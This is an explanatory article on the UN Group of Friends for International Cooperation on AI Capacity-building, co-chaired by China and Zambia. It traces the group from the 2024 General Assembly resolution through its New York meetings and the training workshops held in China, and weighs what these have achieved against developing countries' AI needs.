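# The UN Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building

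## From the 2024 resolution to the launch in New York

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building is an informal group of United Nations member states that discusses how developing countries can acquire the means to use and govern artificial intelligence. Any member state may take part. The Group grew out of a resolution that China steered through the UN General Assembly in July 2024. China proposed the Group that September, and it first met at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. The co-chairs present it as a way to carry out the July resolution.

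### What a group of friends is

At the UN, a "group of friends" is a set of member states that meets informally to promote one subject. Álvaro de Soto formed the first in 1990, while mediating in El Salvador's civil war for the UN Secretary-General. He brought together Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela to help him influence the two sides, as Whitfield recounts in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World* (2025). A peace agreement followed in early 1992. Diplomats then formed groups for other wars, and later for subjects other than war. The Universal Rights Group, in *What are friends for*, counted at least ten new groups in 2018 and 2019, and its list of active groups includes ones on climate and security, water, and drowning prevention.

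Forming a group of friends takes little more than willing ambassadors. According to the United Nations' *Significance of Groups*, a guide for people who organise model UN conferences, groups usually form because delegations find that they already agree on something, or because their governments decide for policy reasons to bring their positions closer. In both cases, the delegations want to keep working together beyond a particular resolution. Some of these groups last for years, hold their own conferences and even set up a secretariat. Members remain free to oppose one another on every other subject. A group of friends has no founding treaty, no share of the UN budget and no power to bind anyone, including its own members. It organises events alongside UN sessions, delivers joint statements and lobbies for resolutions.

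Groups with so little formal structure leave few documents. Whitfield, who interviewed some seventy-five current and former officials about peacemaking groups, found that some groups write terms of reference while others leave no public trace of their work. *With Friends Like These* (Holder, 2023) found that a thematic group, the 27-state Group of Friends of the Protection of Civilians, had apparently not published its objectives or strategy in sixteen years. Groups also become less active over time, and the Universal Rights Group noticed that news of their meetings tends to dwindle. Both patterns are relevant to the AI group, whose public record comes mostly from its co-chairs and from Chinese state media.

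Its subject is AI capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, computing power, data, institutions and rules it needs to use and govern AI. For example, a health ministry that wants software to read chest X-rays in rural clinics may be able to download a model for free, but it still needs computers to run it, technicians to maintain it, scans from local patients to test whether it works on them, and a regulator with enough expertise to reject it if it does not. Help with any of these counts as capacity-building, so the term covers offers that differ greatly in cost, from a two-week course to a data centre.

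### The capacity-building resolution

The Group stems from UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The General Assembly's draft already listed Zambia as a sponsor. Member states held four rounds of consultations on the wording, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), put the number of co-sponsors at 143 in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* includes the United States among them. Xinhua wrote of more than 140 countries "saying yes", but that figure counts co-sponsors, not votes.

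The resolution has fifteen operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done but do not bind governments. In the first, the Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. In the second, it encourages states to include AI in their national development plans and the international community to increase financing, but names no figure.

The main practical measures are in paragraph 5, where the Assembly encourages states, especially developed ones, to expand policy exchanges, technical assistance, worker training, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres, and to hold courses, seminars and workshops. It also encourages technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology may refuse. Paragraph 7 covers open-source AI, whose risks states should weigh along with its benefits, and the protection of linguistic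 diversity in the data that developers use to train language models.

Towards the end of the resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation and calls on the UN system to do more about AI capacity, including through "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". That clause is the closest the resolution comes to providing a basis for the Group, which it does not mention. In the last paragraph, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties that developing countries face, and the resolution does not create a fund.

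The preamble limits the resolution to "the non-military domain" and excludes the development or use of AI for military purposes. This left out the most divisive uses of the technology, which probably made consensus easier to reach.

In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems, a phrase of particular value to China. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) includes a shortened version in its opening sentence, and the newspaper used the phrase again when it reported the Group's launch. Since October 2022, the United States had used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese buyers. Beijing regards those controls as discrimination, and paragraph 6 gave its diplomats agreed UN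 language to quote against them, from a text that Washington had co-sponsored. Wang came close to using it that way in September 2024, when he told a UN audience that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate".

The United States conceded less than this suggests. Paragraph 6 is an appeal to "the international community" as a whole and specifies no measures. It also covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, a phrase from a US resolution of the same spring. Each side could interpret this wording in its own way, and a government that defends its chip controls on security grounds could accept it without changing them.

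That American resolution, number 78/265, was also adopted by consensus, on 21 March 2024. It is broader than the Chinese one. A machine-generated summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists regulatory frameworks, data governance and human rights alongside capacity-building. The Chinese resolution is devoted to capacity-building and does not ask states to adopt safety regulations of their own. Its preamble reaffirms the American resolution. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also thanked the United States for its positive role.

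### Wang Yi's proposal and the Action Plan

China quickly began a programme to follow up the resolution. In early September 2024 it and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries by Wang's count. On 25 September, while heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on the resolution at UN headquarters. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024), President Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia and the Indonesian minister Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan came, along with representatives of more than 80 "countries and international organizations". It gives no separate figure for countries.

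Wang used much of his speech to set out how China thinks the world should govern AI. He wanted a mechanism within the UN in which all countries take part, and he warned that judging by one's own values alone would create division. He then announced a plan for capacity-building. Near the end, he said in one sentence that China proposed "a group of friends" to help implement the resolution and the plan, and welcomed all countries to join. Lingua Sinica, a site that follows Chinese-language media, reports that Wang proposed that China and Zambia set up the Group together, but in the English text that the ministry published, China alone makes the proposal.

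The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) has five goals: connecting AI and digital infrastructure, applying AI in industry, training people, improving the security and diversity of data, and keeping AI safe and controllable. It lists ten actions for China under these goals, including joint laboratories, open-source communities, language data, cooperation on models for health care and farming, an international platform for exchange between companies, and the sharing of methods for testing and certifying AI systems.

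The plan's wording makes some commitments firmer than others. In eight of the ten actions, China "is ready to" do something with other countries, without specifying who acts first. In the other two, both about teaching, the government "will" hold short and medium-term programmes for developing countries, and ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The workshops and seminars are the only promise with a number and a date, so they are the only one an outsider can readily check. The plan does not specify any amount of money or computing power. For the health ministry with the X-ray software, China had firmly offered to train the technicians and was willing to discuss the rest.

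The UN's Deputy Secretary-General had larger things in mind. Amina Mohammed, in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, told the same audience that a handful of companies, and even fewer countries, hold most of the world's AI capacity. She wanted countries to pool expertise and training data, and she put forward three recommendations that a UN advisory body had published the week before:

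- a network to connect AI centres in different countries and supply them with expertise and data
- a Global Fund on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030
- a global data framework, so that local AI industries can grow

She added that without adequate guardrails AI could widen existing inequalities, and she focused on women and girls, who in many places lack the education needed for a career in AI.

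Some of this overlaps with the Chinese plan. Joint laboratories could become part of a network of centres, and one of the plan's goals includes exploring "a global data-sharing platform". The plan also has a passage on the digital rights of women and children, but it has no equivalent of the fund. In her prepared text, Mohammed thanked both host governments but did not mention the Action Plan or the proposed Group. She urged partnerships in line with the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that member states had adopted days earlier.

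### The launch on 3 December 2024

The Group was established ten weeks later at a meeting that lasted about 80 minutes, judging by the recording on UN Web TV. The description of that recording, titled *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, presents the meeting as a follow-up to the capacity-building resolution, the Global Digital Compact and the Action Plan. The stated aim was to help member states "make good use of this platform" and carry out the existing plans.

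UN member states adopted the first two of those three documents together, whereas China wrote the third. Chinese commentators tied the Group to different documents. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, expected it to be a key part of advancing the Compact's work on capacity-building (Zeng, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*). *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He, 2024), a commentary from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, described the Group as a key component in advancing the Action Plan. A government that held the first view could come to New York to support a UN agreement, while on the second view it was helping with a Chinese programme.

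According to China Daily, Fu said in his speech that the Group would foster broad partnerships, take practical action and support sustainable development through AI. He called for "championing multilateralism". His call for equal opportunities for all nations in an open and non-discriminatory environment echoes paragraph 6 of the resolution. He also said that good AI development needs robust guardrails and that AI "must always be under human control".

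Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* is more sceptical. It argues that China uses words such as "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" to promote state-centred rules as an alternative to norms that stress individual rights or Western leadership. Wang's remarks in September about judging by one's own values fit that reading. But "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" are also everyday UN vocabulary, and a delegate could applaud them without noticing any programme behind them. Fu has since described the Group's purpose as broader than training and infrastructure. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, from May 2026, he said the Group exists because the global governance of AI needs to keep pace with the times.

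Prudence Kaoma, acting permanent secretary in Zambia's finance ministry, spoke for her country, the other co-chair. According to He, she said the international community should bridge the "intelligence gap" and support a key role for the UN in governing AI, and she asked all countries to back the Group. Lingua Sinica also names Kaoma, but China Daily attributes almost the same remarks to Emmanuel Pamu, a permanent secretary in the same ministry. Most likely, Kaoma stood in for Pamu and the newspaper worked from an earlier list of speakers, but no report confirms this.

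The attendance figures come from the Chinese side. He wrote that representatives from over 80 countries attended, and China Daily reported more than 80 countries besides the two chairs. China Daily named nine of them: Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. If the list is right, all five permanent members of the Security Council were represented, a few weeks after an American election and during a dispute over chips. Neither newspaper gave the rank of the American, British or French representatives or reported anything they said. Neither distinguished governments that had joined the Group from those that had sent a diplomat to listen.

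## The co-chairs and the participating countries

Fu Cong of China and Chola Milambo of Zambia co-chair the Group. Each is his country's permanent representative, or ambassador, to the UN. Much less is public about which other countries belong to the Group.

### Fu Cong and Chola Milambo

Fu has spent most of his career on arms control. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, he worked in the foreign ministry's arms control department from 1997 to 2004 and headed it from 2018 to 2022. He also spent six years as an adviser to the head of the World Health Organization and about a year as the ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, and he was ambassador to the European Union just before he came to New York. His arms control background is slightly odd for the Group, since the capacity-building resolution excludes military uses of AI.

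Fu probably did not design the policy he represents. He presented his credentials on 16 April 2024, eleven weeks before the General Assembly adopted the resolution (Zhang, 2024, *New envoy reaffirms Beijing's support to UN*). His own account, in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), begins in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative. The Group is also one of many tasks for him. He was still in his post on 3 December 2026, two years to the day after the Group's launch. That day, according to CGTN's *China urges end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026), he delivered a joint statement for 28 states against "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions imposed without Security Council approval.

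Milambo is an economist. He worked for Zambia's central bank, tax authority and finance ministry, and later for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Zambia Presents Credentials*. He took up his post in New York in May 2022.

It is unconfirmed whether Milambo was still Zambia's permanent representative in December 2026. Zambia's mission named him in that post on 10 September, in *United Nations (UN) General Assembly Adopts “Correct the Map” Resolution*. President Hakainde Hichilema had won re-election the month before, so there was no new government to replace him, but Milambo had by then served more than four years, a long posting for a diplomat.

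### Why Zambia was a useful partner

Neither government appears to have publicly explained why China chose Zambia. The most likely reason is Milambo's work on the Global Digital Compact. He and Anna Karin Eneström, then Sweden's ambassador, led the negotiations as "co-facilitators". Co-facilitators hear what each government wants, draft a text, and revise it until enough governments can accept it. By the time China proposed the Group, Milambo had spent months listening to other delegations' views on digital policy, including AI.

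The General Assembly adopted the Compact, which is not a treaty, in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. According to a summary by Zambia's Mission to the UN, governments undertake to connect all people, schools and hospitals to the internet, uphold human rights and protect children online, and make their national data rules compatible. They also agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the UN, and Fu has since urged the Group to help advance both.

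Milambo's part in the negotiations also makes the Group's link to the Compact more credible. If China had been the sole chair, the Group would have looked much more like an extension of China's Action Plan.

Milambo also had contacts in Beijing, where he and Eneström, Sweden's ambassador, held consultations on the Compact in April 2024. The subjects included AI governance, internet access, fair trade and network security, according to *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators visited China in April 2024*, a short notice from Zambia's mission. The visit came less than three months before the Assembly adopted the capacity-building resolution, which Zambia sponsored. The timing is weak evidence of a bargain, since Eneström was on the same trip and co-facilitators are supposed to consult governments with strong views.

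Zambia's standing among poorer countries was probably another attraction. It is one of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, and its foreign minister chaired their annual ministerial meeting in September 2025, according to *New York Mission Newsletter Edition 4* (2026). In 2026 Milambo became a vice-president of the board that oversees the UN Development Programme. He also co-chaired that year's UN forum on science, technology and innovation, according to his official biography, *H.E. Ambassador Chola Milambo, PhD*. The Group had tied its May 2025 event to that year's forum, and it met in May 2026 on the eve of the forum he co-chaired.

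China and Zambia are unequal partners. Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, and China was its largest government creditor in the restructuring that followed. Chinese officials speak warmly of the relationship. When President Hichilema won re-election, a foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing promised to deepen the two countries' "comprehensive strategic cooperative partnership", according to People's Daily's *China congratulates Zambian President Hakainde Hichilema on re-election* (2026).

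But Zambia also pursues its own aims at the UN, and some could be awkward for China. Zambia, Mexico, Nepal and Norway steered the negotiations on the Seville Commitment, the 2025 UN agreement on financing for development. Zambia then offered to host the first Borrowers' Forum, where indebted countries are to share information and coordinate. Zambia's mission reports in *Financing for Development and Zambia's Impact Within the UN* (2025) that a senior UN official said the forum would address power imbalances in debt negotiations. China is a large lender and is often on the other side of those negotiations.

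According to the same newsletter, Milambo and Prudence Kaoma, the finance official who probably spoke for Zambia at the Group's launch, were both in Zambia's delegation to Seville. Zambia seems to treat AI capacity as part of development policy, and has sent people who know about budgets and loans.

### What Zambia wants

Milambo's message changed little between 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 he told a Group event that capacity-building must be "aligned with national development priorities and implemented through genuine partnerships" (Zhang, 2025, *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*). A year later he argued that developing countries should stop asking whether to engage with AI and ask how to do so on fair terms that serve their own priorities. He also called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to a press statement from his mission, *Zambia Reaffirms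 Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026).

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, had a different emphasis when he spoke at the same 2026 event. According to the Zambian account, he talked about uses of AI, such as tutoring in secondary schools and tools for medical diagnosis, and about leadership in AI talent and innovation. The two positions are compatible, but they lead to different spending. A working program would give the health ministry with the X-ray software what Chen described, but meeting Milambo's standard would also require a local institution that can train the people who maintain it.

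Zambia has taken a similar position in direct talks with China. In August 2026 the two countries began discussing closer AI cooperation, covering infrastructure, skills and applications suited to local needs. Senior Zambian officials attached sovereignty conditions (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). In AI policy, "sovereignty" usually means a government's control over its data and the systems it depends on.

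Two projects followed within three months:

- On 26 October, Mulungushi University in central Zambia gained a Confucius Institute devoted to AI. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres at foreign universities that mostly teach language and culture. This is the first in Africa to focus on AI, according to Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026).
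- On 2 November, the Chinese technology company Huawei began a training programme in Lusaka with the Smart Zambia Institute, a government agency. Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026) lists national AI strategy, large language models, data centres and AI agents among its subjects.

Both projects count as capacity-building, and a university institute comes fairly close to what Milambo asked for. The Huawei programme is harder to judge because the company sells data-centre equipment and was teaching potential customers about data centres. Neither Xinhua report mentions the Group. China and Zambia could have arranged both projects without it, and the projects are better evidence of a close bilateral relationship than of anything the Group has achieved.

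### How the co-chairs divide the work

China and Zambia are formally equal co-chairs of the Group. Both countries' ambassadors chaired the May 2026 meeting. The named organisers of the May 2025 event include both missions and the China Association for Science and Technology, a national federation of scientific societies. According to the association's own report, *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026), its international department also supported the 2026 meeting, and several of its advisers spoke there. No Zambian institution seems to have played a comparable role.

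In their clearest joint act, China and Zambia sent out a questionnaire in April 2025 "on behalf of the Group of Friends", asking the wider UN membership and international organisations what they wanted from the Group. Fu said at the May 2025 event that a lot of feedback had come in and called it "very encouraging". He did not say how many governments had answered or what they had asked for, and the co-chairs do not appear to have published the replies.

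He did say that, as a result, "China will hold regular Group of Friends activities". He did not mention Zambia in that sentence, although it had helped to send the questionnaire. In his speech a year later, Fu said that China and Zambia would together keep asking member states for their views, but the three workshops he counted had all taken place in China. Zambia helps to consult other governments, while China does most of the organising and presumably provides most of the money, though neither country has published accounts.

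China's influence also shows in the official record. *From Divide to Synergy* (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, 2025), a summary of the May 2025 event, makes five recommendations. The first is to uphold fairness and inclusiveness and to "respect and protect the rights of developing countries" to develop and use AI on an equal footing. It repeats a passage from Fu's speech at the event word for word. None of the five includes the point Milambo made there about national development priorities. The omission may mean only that a Chinese diplomat wrote the summary, but that is the version on the UN's website.

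### Who the members are

Wang Yi invited every country to join, but no government apart from the co-chairs appears to have announced that it did. The Group has no public membership list, and there is no sign of published terms of reference or a procedure for joining. Fu named no members in his May 2026 speech, but he referred to the Group's "open meetings", which suggests that any UN delegation may attend.

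The published figures count attendance, whether diplomats came to support the Group, to report back on what China is doing, or out of interest in the subject. The figures are also imprecise, because the organisers often count countries and international organisations together, as the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025) does.

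Besides the co-chairs, Zhang lists ambassadors from Costa Rica, Spain, Pakistan, Zimbabwe, Indonesia and Russia as speakers at a meeting in May 2025. Pakistan's ambassador praised DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open AI models, as an opportunity for cooperation among developing countries. Zimbabwe's ambassador stressed human oversight and wanted research institutions in developing countries to work together more closely. These countries have taken an active part, but in the remarks Zhang reports, none of their ambassadors declared membership of the group.

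Japan runs a group with a similar name that handles membership quite differently. In 2023 the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, founded in May 2024, consists of countries that support the process. Governments join on a definite date. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives 2 May 2024 as the date Australia joined. Japan publishes the members' names. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the membership in October 2025 at 57 countries and the European Union, and names the three newest members.

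The comparison is a little unfair, because Japan's group is not a UN group of friends, and UN groups often leave few documents. A published list also does not show how active a group's members are, but outsiders can use it to check whether the group is growing and who has left. They cannot do that for the China–Zambia group, so they cannot use membership to test Fu's 2026 claim that the group had "grown from strength to strength".

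The vagueness may suit everyone involved. The co-chairs can cite a large attendance, and a government wary of China can send someone without having to explain at home why it joined.

Some governments evidently see no conflict between the two groups. Five of the nine countries that China Daily named at the launch are on Japan's list: the United States, Britain, France, Egypt and Indonesia. Egypt and Indonesia joined Japan's group after the launch, between February and October 2025, and Indonesia's ambassador spoke at the China–Zambia event that May.

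## The meetings in New York and the workshops in China

After the launch, the Group held at least two more meetings in New York, in May 2025 and May 2026. China also ran short workshops for foreign officials, which Fu counts among the Group's activities. The meetings consisted mostly of speeches and presentations. The workshops were closer to what most people would call capacity-building, although some had little visible connection with the Group.

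### The side event of May 2025

The Group held a 75-minute meeting titled "From Divide to Synergy" at UN headquarters on 6 May 2025. It was a "side event", which delegations organise in connection with an official UN session, in this case the annual forum on science, technology and innovation.

The speakers included several ambassadors and the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Two Chinese engineers then presented uses of AI, according to the China Association for Science and Technology. They were Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, and Liu He, from a petroleum research institute.

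The summary by China's Permanent Mission to the UN lists seven subjects, including engineering skills in Africa, open-source AI and the digital transformation of traditional industries. Even without the opening speeches, each subject would have had less than eleven minutes on average.

Besides the call for fairness taken from Fu's speech, the summary recommends more practical exchanges, open dialogue and shared resources, closer cooperation among scientists and engineers, and using AI "to bridge ancient wisdom with modern innovation". None of the recommendations specifies who should act, by when or with what money. The document follows a template with a prompt for five or six "key recommendations for action", so the mission may have written them only to complete the template. There is no sign that the delegates agreed on the list.

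### The engineering meeting of May 2026

The meeting on 5 May 2026 was about twice as long, at nearly two and a half hours. According to UN Web TV's *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building*, it would present case studies and support the Global Digital Compact and the capacity-building resolution. Its stated purpose was based only on texts that the whole UN membership had adopted, whereas the description of the launch had also mentioned China's Action Plan.

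Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, called for international cooperation on policy, science and capacity-building. The Chinese experts Guo Huadong, Wang Jian and Song Haitao spoke about engineering, disaster prevention and "deep space computing". Disaster prevention is obviously useful to poor countries, but it is less clear how most of them would use deep space computing.

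No recommendations or joint statement from this meeting appear to be public. The China Association for Science and Technology reports that national representatives praised the Group and "China's scientific community", and wanted to establish cooperative frameworks, which the 2025 summary had already recommended. Fu announced that a workshop would be held in Zhejiang province at the end of the month.

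The association, whose advisers gave the presentations in 2026, has shaped the content of these meetings more than its modest billing suggests. It probably also influenced the choice of theme, since AI for engineering in Africa was the first subject on the 2025 list and engineering became the title a year later. Luo Hui, who spoke for the association both times, is executive secretary of its Communist Party leadership group, so the association is less independent of the state than many national scientific bodies are.

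Its involvement gives the Group technical expertise that diplomats could not supply. But the association describes presentations by five experts, all of them Chinese, so a delegate who wanted to know how Kenya or Vietnam had handled the same problems would have had to learn it from the general discussion.

### The fourth meeting

Fu told the May 2026 audience that the Group had convened four "open meetings". Only three are easy to identify: the launch, the side event and the May 2026 meeting itself. If he did not count that meeting, two of the four are hard to identify.

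One candidate is the high-level meeting of 25 September 2024, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China and Zambia co-hosted. The Group did not exist yet, as Wang Yi proposed it at that meeting. But Fu seems to have counted generously. He spoke of "the past two years since its establishment" when the Group was seventeen months old, and his total of three workshops appears to include one from before the launch. However, UN Web TV called the December 2024 launch the Group's "first meeting". The Group may equally have held an unreported meeting.

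No later meeting of the Group appears to be on the public record. A separate body, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, organised an AI seminar in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Geneva "Group of Friends of Global Governance" Holds Seminar on AI for Good and for All* (2026). The seminar is easy to mistake for a meeting of the Group because the two bodies have similar names and China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, spoke at it.

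### The workshops

China and the UN held the first workshop in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, three months before the Group's launch. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening, according to *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), a notice from the city's economic and information technology commission (SHEITC). The workshop was meant to help representatives of the Global South better understand AI trends, according to Global Times' *China, UN aim to bridge global AI development gap through capacity building* (2024).

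The second workshop, which has the clearest link to the Group, opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing six days after the 2025 side event. Milambo spoke at the opening as co-chair and praised China's "leading role", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025). The ministry hosted the workshop and the university organised it.

The third workshop began on 20 October 2025 at East China Normal University in Shanghai. In *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), the ministry presents it as a step in carrying out the resolution and the Action Plan, and does not mention the Group.

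In May 2026 the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) ran a workshop in Hangzhou, Zhejiang. Fu had announced this workshop and described it as co-hosted by the Group. In the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, UN DESA's head, Li Junhua, thanked the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province, Zhejiang University and "all our partners", but named neither the Group nor Zambia. The Group may have helped without being named, or Fu may have attached its name to a workshop that China and UN DESA had arranged between themselves.

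More is publicly known about what the Hangzhou workshop covered than about the other workshops. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials* describes an invitation-only, five-day study tour for about twenty senior officials. The programme covered national AI strategies, regulation and coordination between ministries, and included visits to institutions that do this work. It also drew on China's experience of using AI to support small businesses and reduce poverty. Li Junhua said the programme emphasised government because a UN survey had found that very few countries had rules for the responsible use of AI in public administration.

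The latest workshop took place at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026. The Chinese authorities call it the fourth, so they do not count Hangzhou. A foreign ministry spokesperson presented it as a first step towards a new Chinese pledge of 5,000 training places, as Wan and Shao report in *Foreign Ministry: Ready to Work with All Parties to Make AI Deliver Lasting Value* (2026).

| Workshop | Dates | Reported participation |
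|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 3–6 September 2024 | Nearly 40 countries |
| Tsinghua University, Beijing | Opened 12 May 2025 | Nearly 40 countries and regional organisations |
| East China Normal University, Shanghai | Opened 20 October 2025 | Officials from over 20 countries |
| Hangzhou, with UN DESA | Five days in late May 2026 | About 20 officials (planned) |
| Peking University, Beijing | 7–12 September 2026 | 37 countries |

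The participants were mostly government officials, and the workshops whose length is public lasted four to six days. That is long enough to compare national strategies and visit some companies or agencies, but not to train an engineer. An official from the health ministry with the X-ray software could learn what to ask a supplier, but the ministry would still need technicians and computers.

Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, acknowledged at Peking University that capacity-building takes more than this. He said that one-sided giving was not the key to it, and that developing countries needed the underlying ability to develop AI for themselves, according to Yicai's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends Opening of the Fourth Workshop on AI Capacity-Building* (2026). This is close to Milambo's call for investment in local engineers and institutions. China Daily's *Harnessing AI to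 narrow world tech gap* (2026) reports that officials and experts at the workshop wanted better access to talent, infrastructure, AI models and governance expertise. A week in Beijing can provide some governance expertise and perhaps contacts who could help with the rest.

In the Action Plan, China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, the plan's only promise with both a number and a date. Only two workshops in this series took place between the plan's announcement and that deadline, or three counting the earlier one in Shanghai. China may have met the target with courses outside the series.

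### Attendance and trainee numbers

Reported attendance at the New York meetings has fallen. China Daily counted more than 80 countries at the launch, excluding the co-chairs. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reports more than 70 countries, plus international organisations, at the May 2025 event. The China Association for Science and Technology also reports "more than 70" for that event, but its figure includes the organisations. The association reports more than 50 countries and organisations combined for May 2026.

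The first drop, from 80 to 70, may be partly due to a difference in counting. The second is harder to explain this way, because the association used the same unit both times. But by the association's figures, the number of people rose from over 100 to over 120, so either fewer delegations sent more people each, or more of the audience were guests and experts.

The number of countries attending may have fallen for ordinary reasons. A launch attracts diplomats who want to see what a new group is, and some of them do not return. In 2026, small missions may have been unable to spare someone for a two-and-a-half-hour meeting on engineering.

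Governments may also have lost interest in the Group or become warier of it. None of the published accounts gives a reason, and three meetings are too few to establish a trend.

The trainee figures are more puzzling. On 6 May 2025 Fu said that China had convened two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. But the only Beijing workshop in the series at that stage, at Tsinghua, opened six days later. In May 2026 Fu gave the total for three workshops as "nearly 200 representatives from member states". If both statements cover the same series, the third workshop added fewer than twenty people, even though officials from over twenty countries attended it.

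China may have held another seminar in Beijing, outside the numbered series, before May 2025. The word "seminar" is not proof of a separate event, since CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024) also uses it for the first Shanghai workshop. Fu may instead have counted Tsinghua before it took place, using the expected attendance. Or the two totals may count different groups, because "participants" could include Chinese lecturers and UN staff, while "representatives from member states" would not.

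The later of the two totals fits the other reports better. The first three workshops drew roughly 100 national delegations, counting a country each time it attended, and two people from each would make about 200. Hangzhou had about twenty places, and at least one person came from each of the 37 countries at Peking University, so the total by September 2026 was probably above 250. This estimate is rough because China has not published a list of participants.

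### The scale of the need

*Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-building* (July 2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General requested in the Global Digital Compact, describes what poorer countries lack and how donors might pay for it. It sorts countries into five levels. At level 0, a country has unreliable internet connections and electricity, little computing power, few usable datasets and hardly any expertise in government. At level 1, it usually has a national AI strategy, some basic computing in a university or government agency, and early trials in fields such as health and farming.

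To move up from level 0, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models, together with a national strategy and international cooperation. The Secretary-General proposed a fund with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could put a group of countries on the path from level 0 to level 1 within two to four years. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.7*, a page that tracks progress on such commitments, meetings with partners on how to follow up on the report were due between September and December 2025.

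The workshops look most useful when compared with the number of countries that need a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN member states, about 114 countries, had none. Among the least developed countries, which include Zambia, the share was 84%. More than 250 training places would be enough for two officials from every country without a strategy, and the Secretary-General recommended training for the officials who lead this work. But there is no way to tell how many places went to those countries.

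The workshops do little to meet the other needs. They do not provide computing power or datasets, and a few days' training cannot produce the skilled workforce that the Secretary-General's report describes. The report suggests courses at local universities, incentives for graduates to stay in the country, and continuous investment because skills go out of date. China may be paying for some of this through other programmes. It has not published what the workshops cost, so outsiders cannot compare its spending with the proposed fund.

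The same report gives an example of how to measure results. Germany's development agency, GIZ, runs a five-module course for policymakers, who draft tools such as procurement guidelines and methods for assessing the impact of algorithms. GIZ followed up with participants and found that more than 87% had implemented national AI strategies within eighteen months of finishing. The figure is weaker evidence of the course's effect than it seems, because a strategy is the work of a whole government, and the report does not give the number of trainees or compare their countries with others that sent nobody.

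The Chinese workshops appear to have had no comparable follow-up and no independent evaluation. The closest equivalent is China's own progress report on the Action Plan, from October 2026. A foreign ministry spokesperson described it as a review of results, practical experience and "vivid cases", according to Li and Xie in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). More than eighteen months after the Shanghai workshop and about a year after the Tsinghua one, Fu had reported only attendance figures for the first three workshops.

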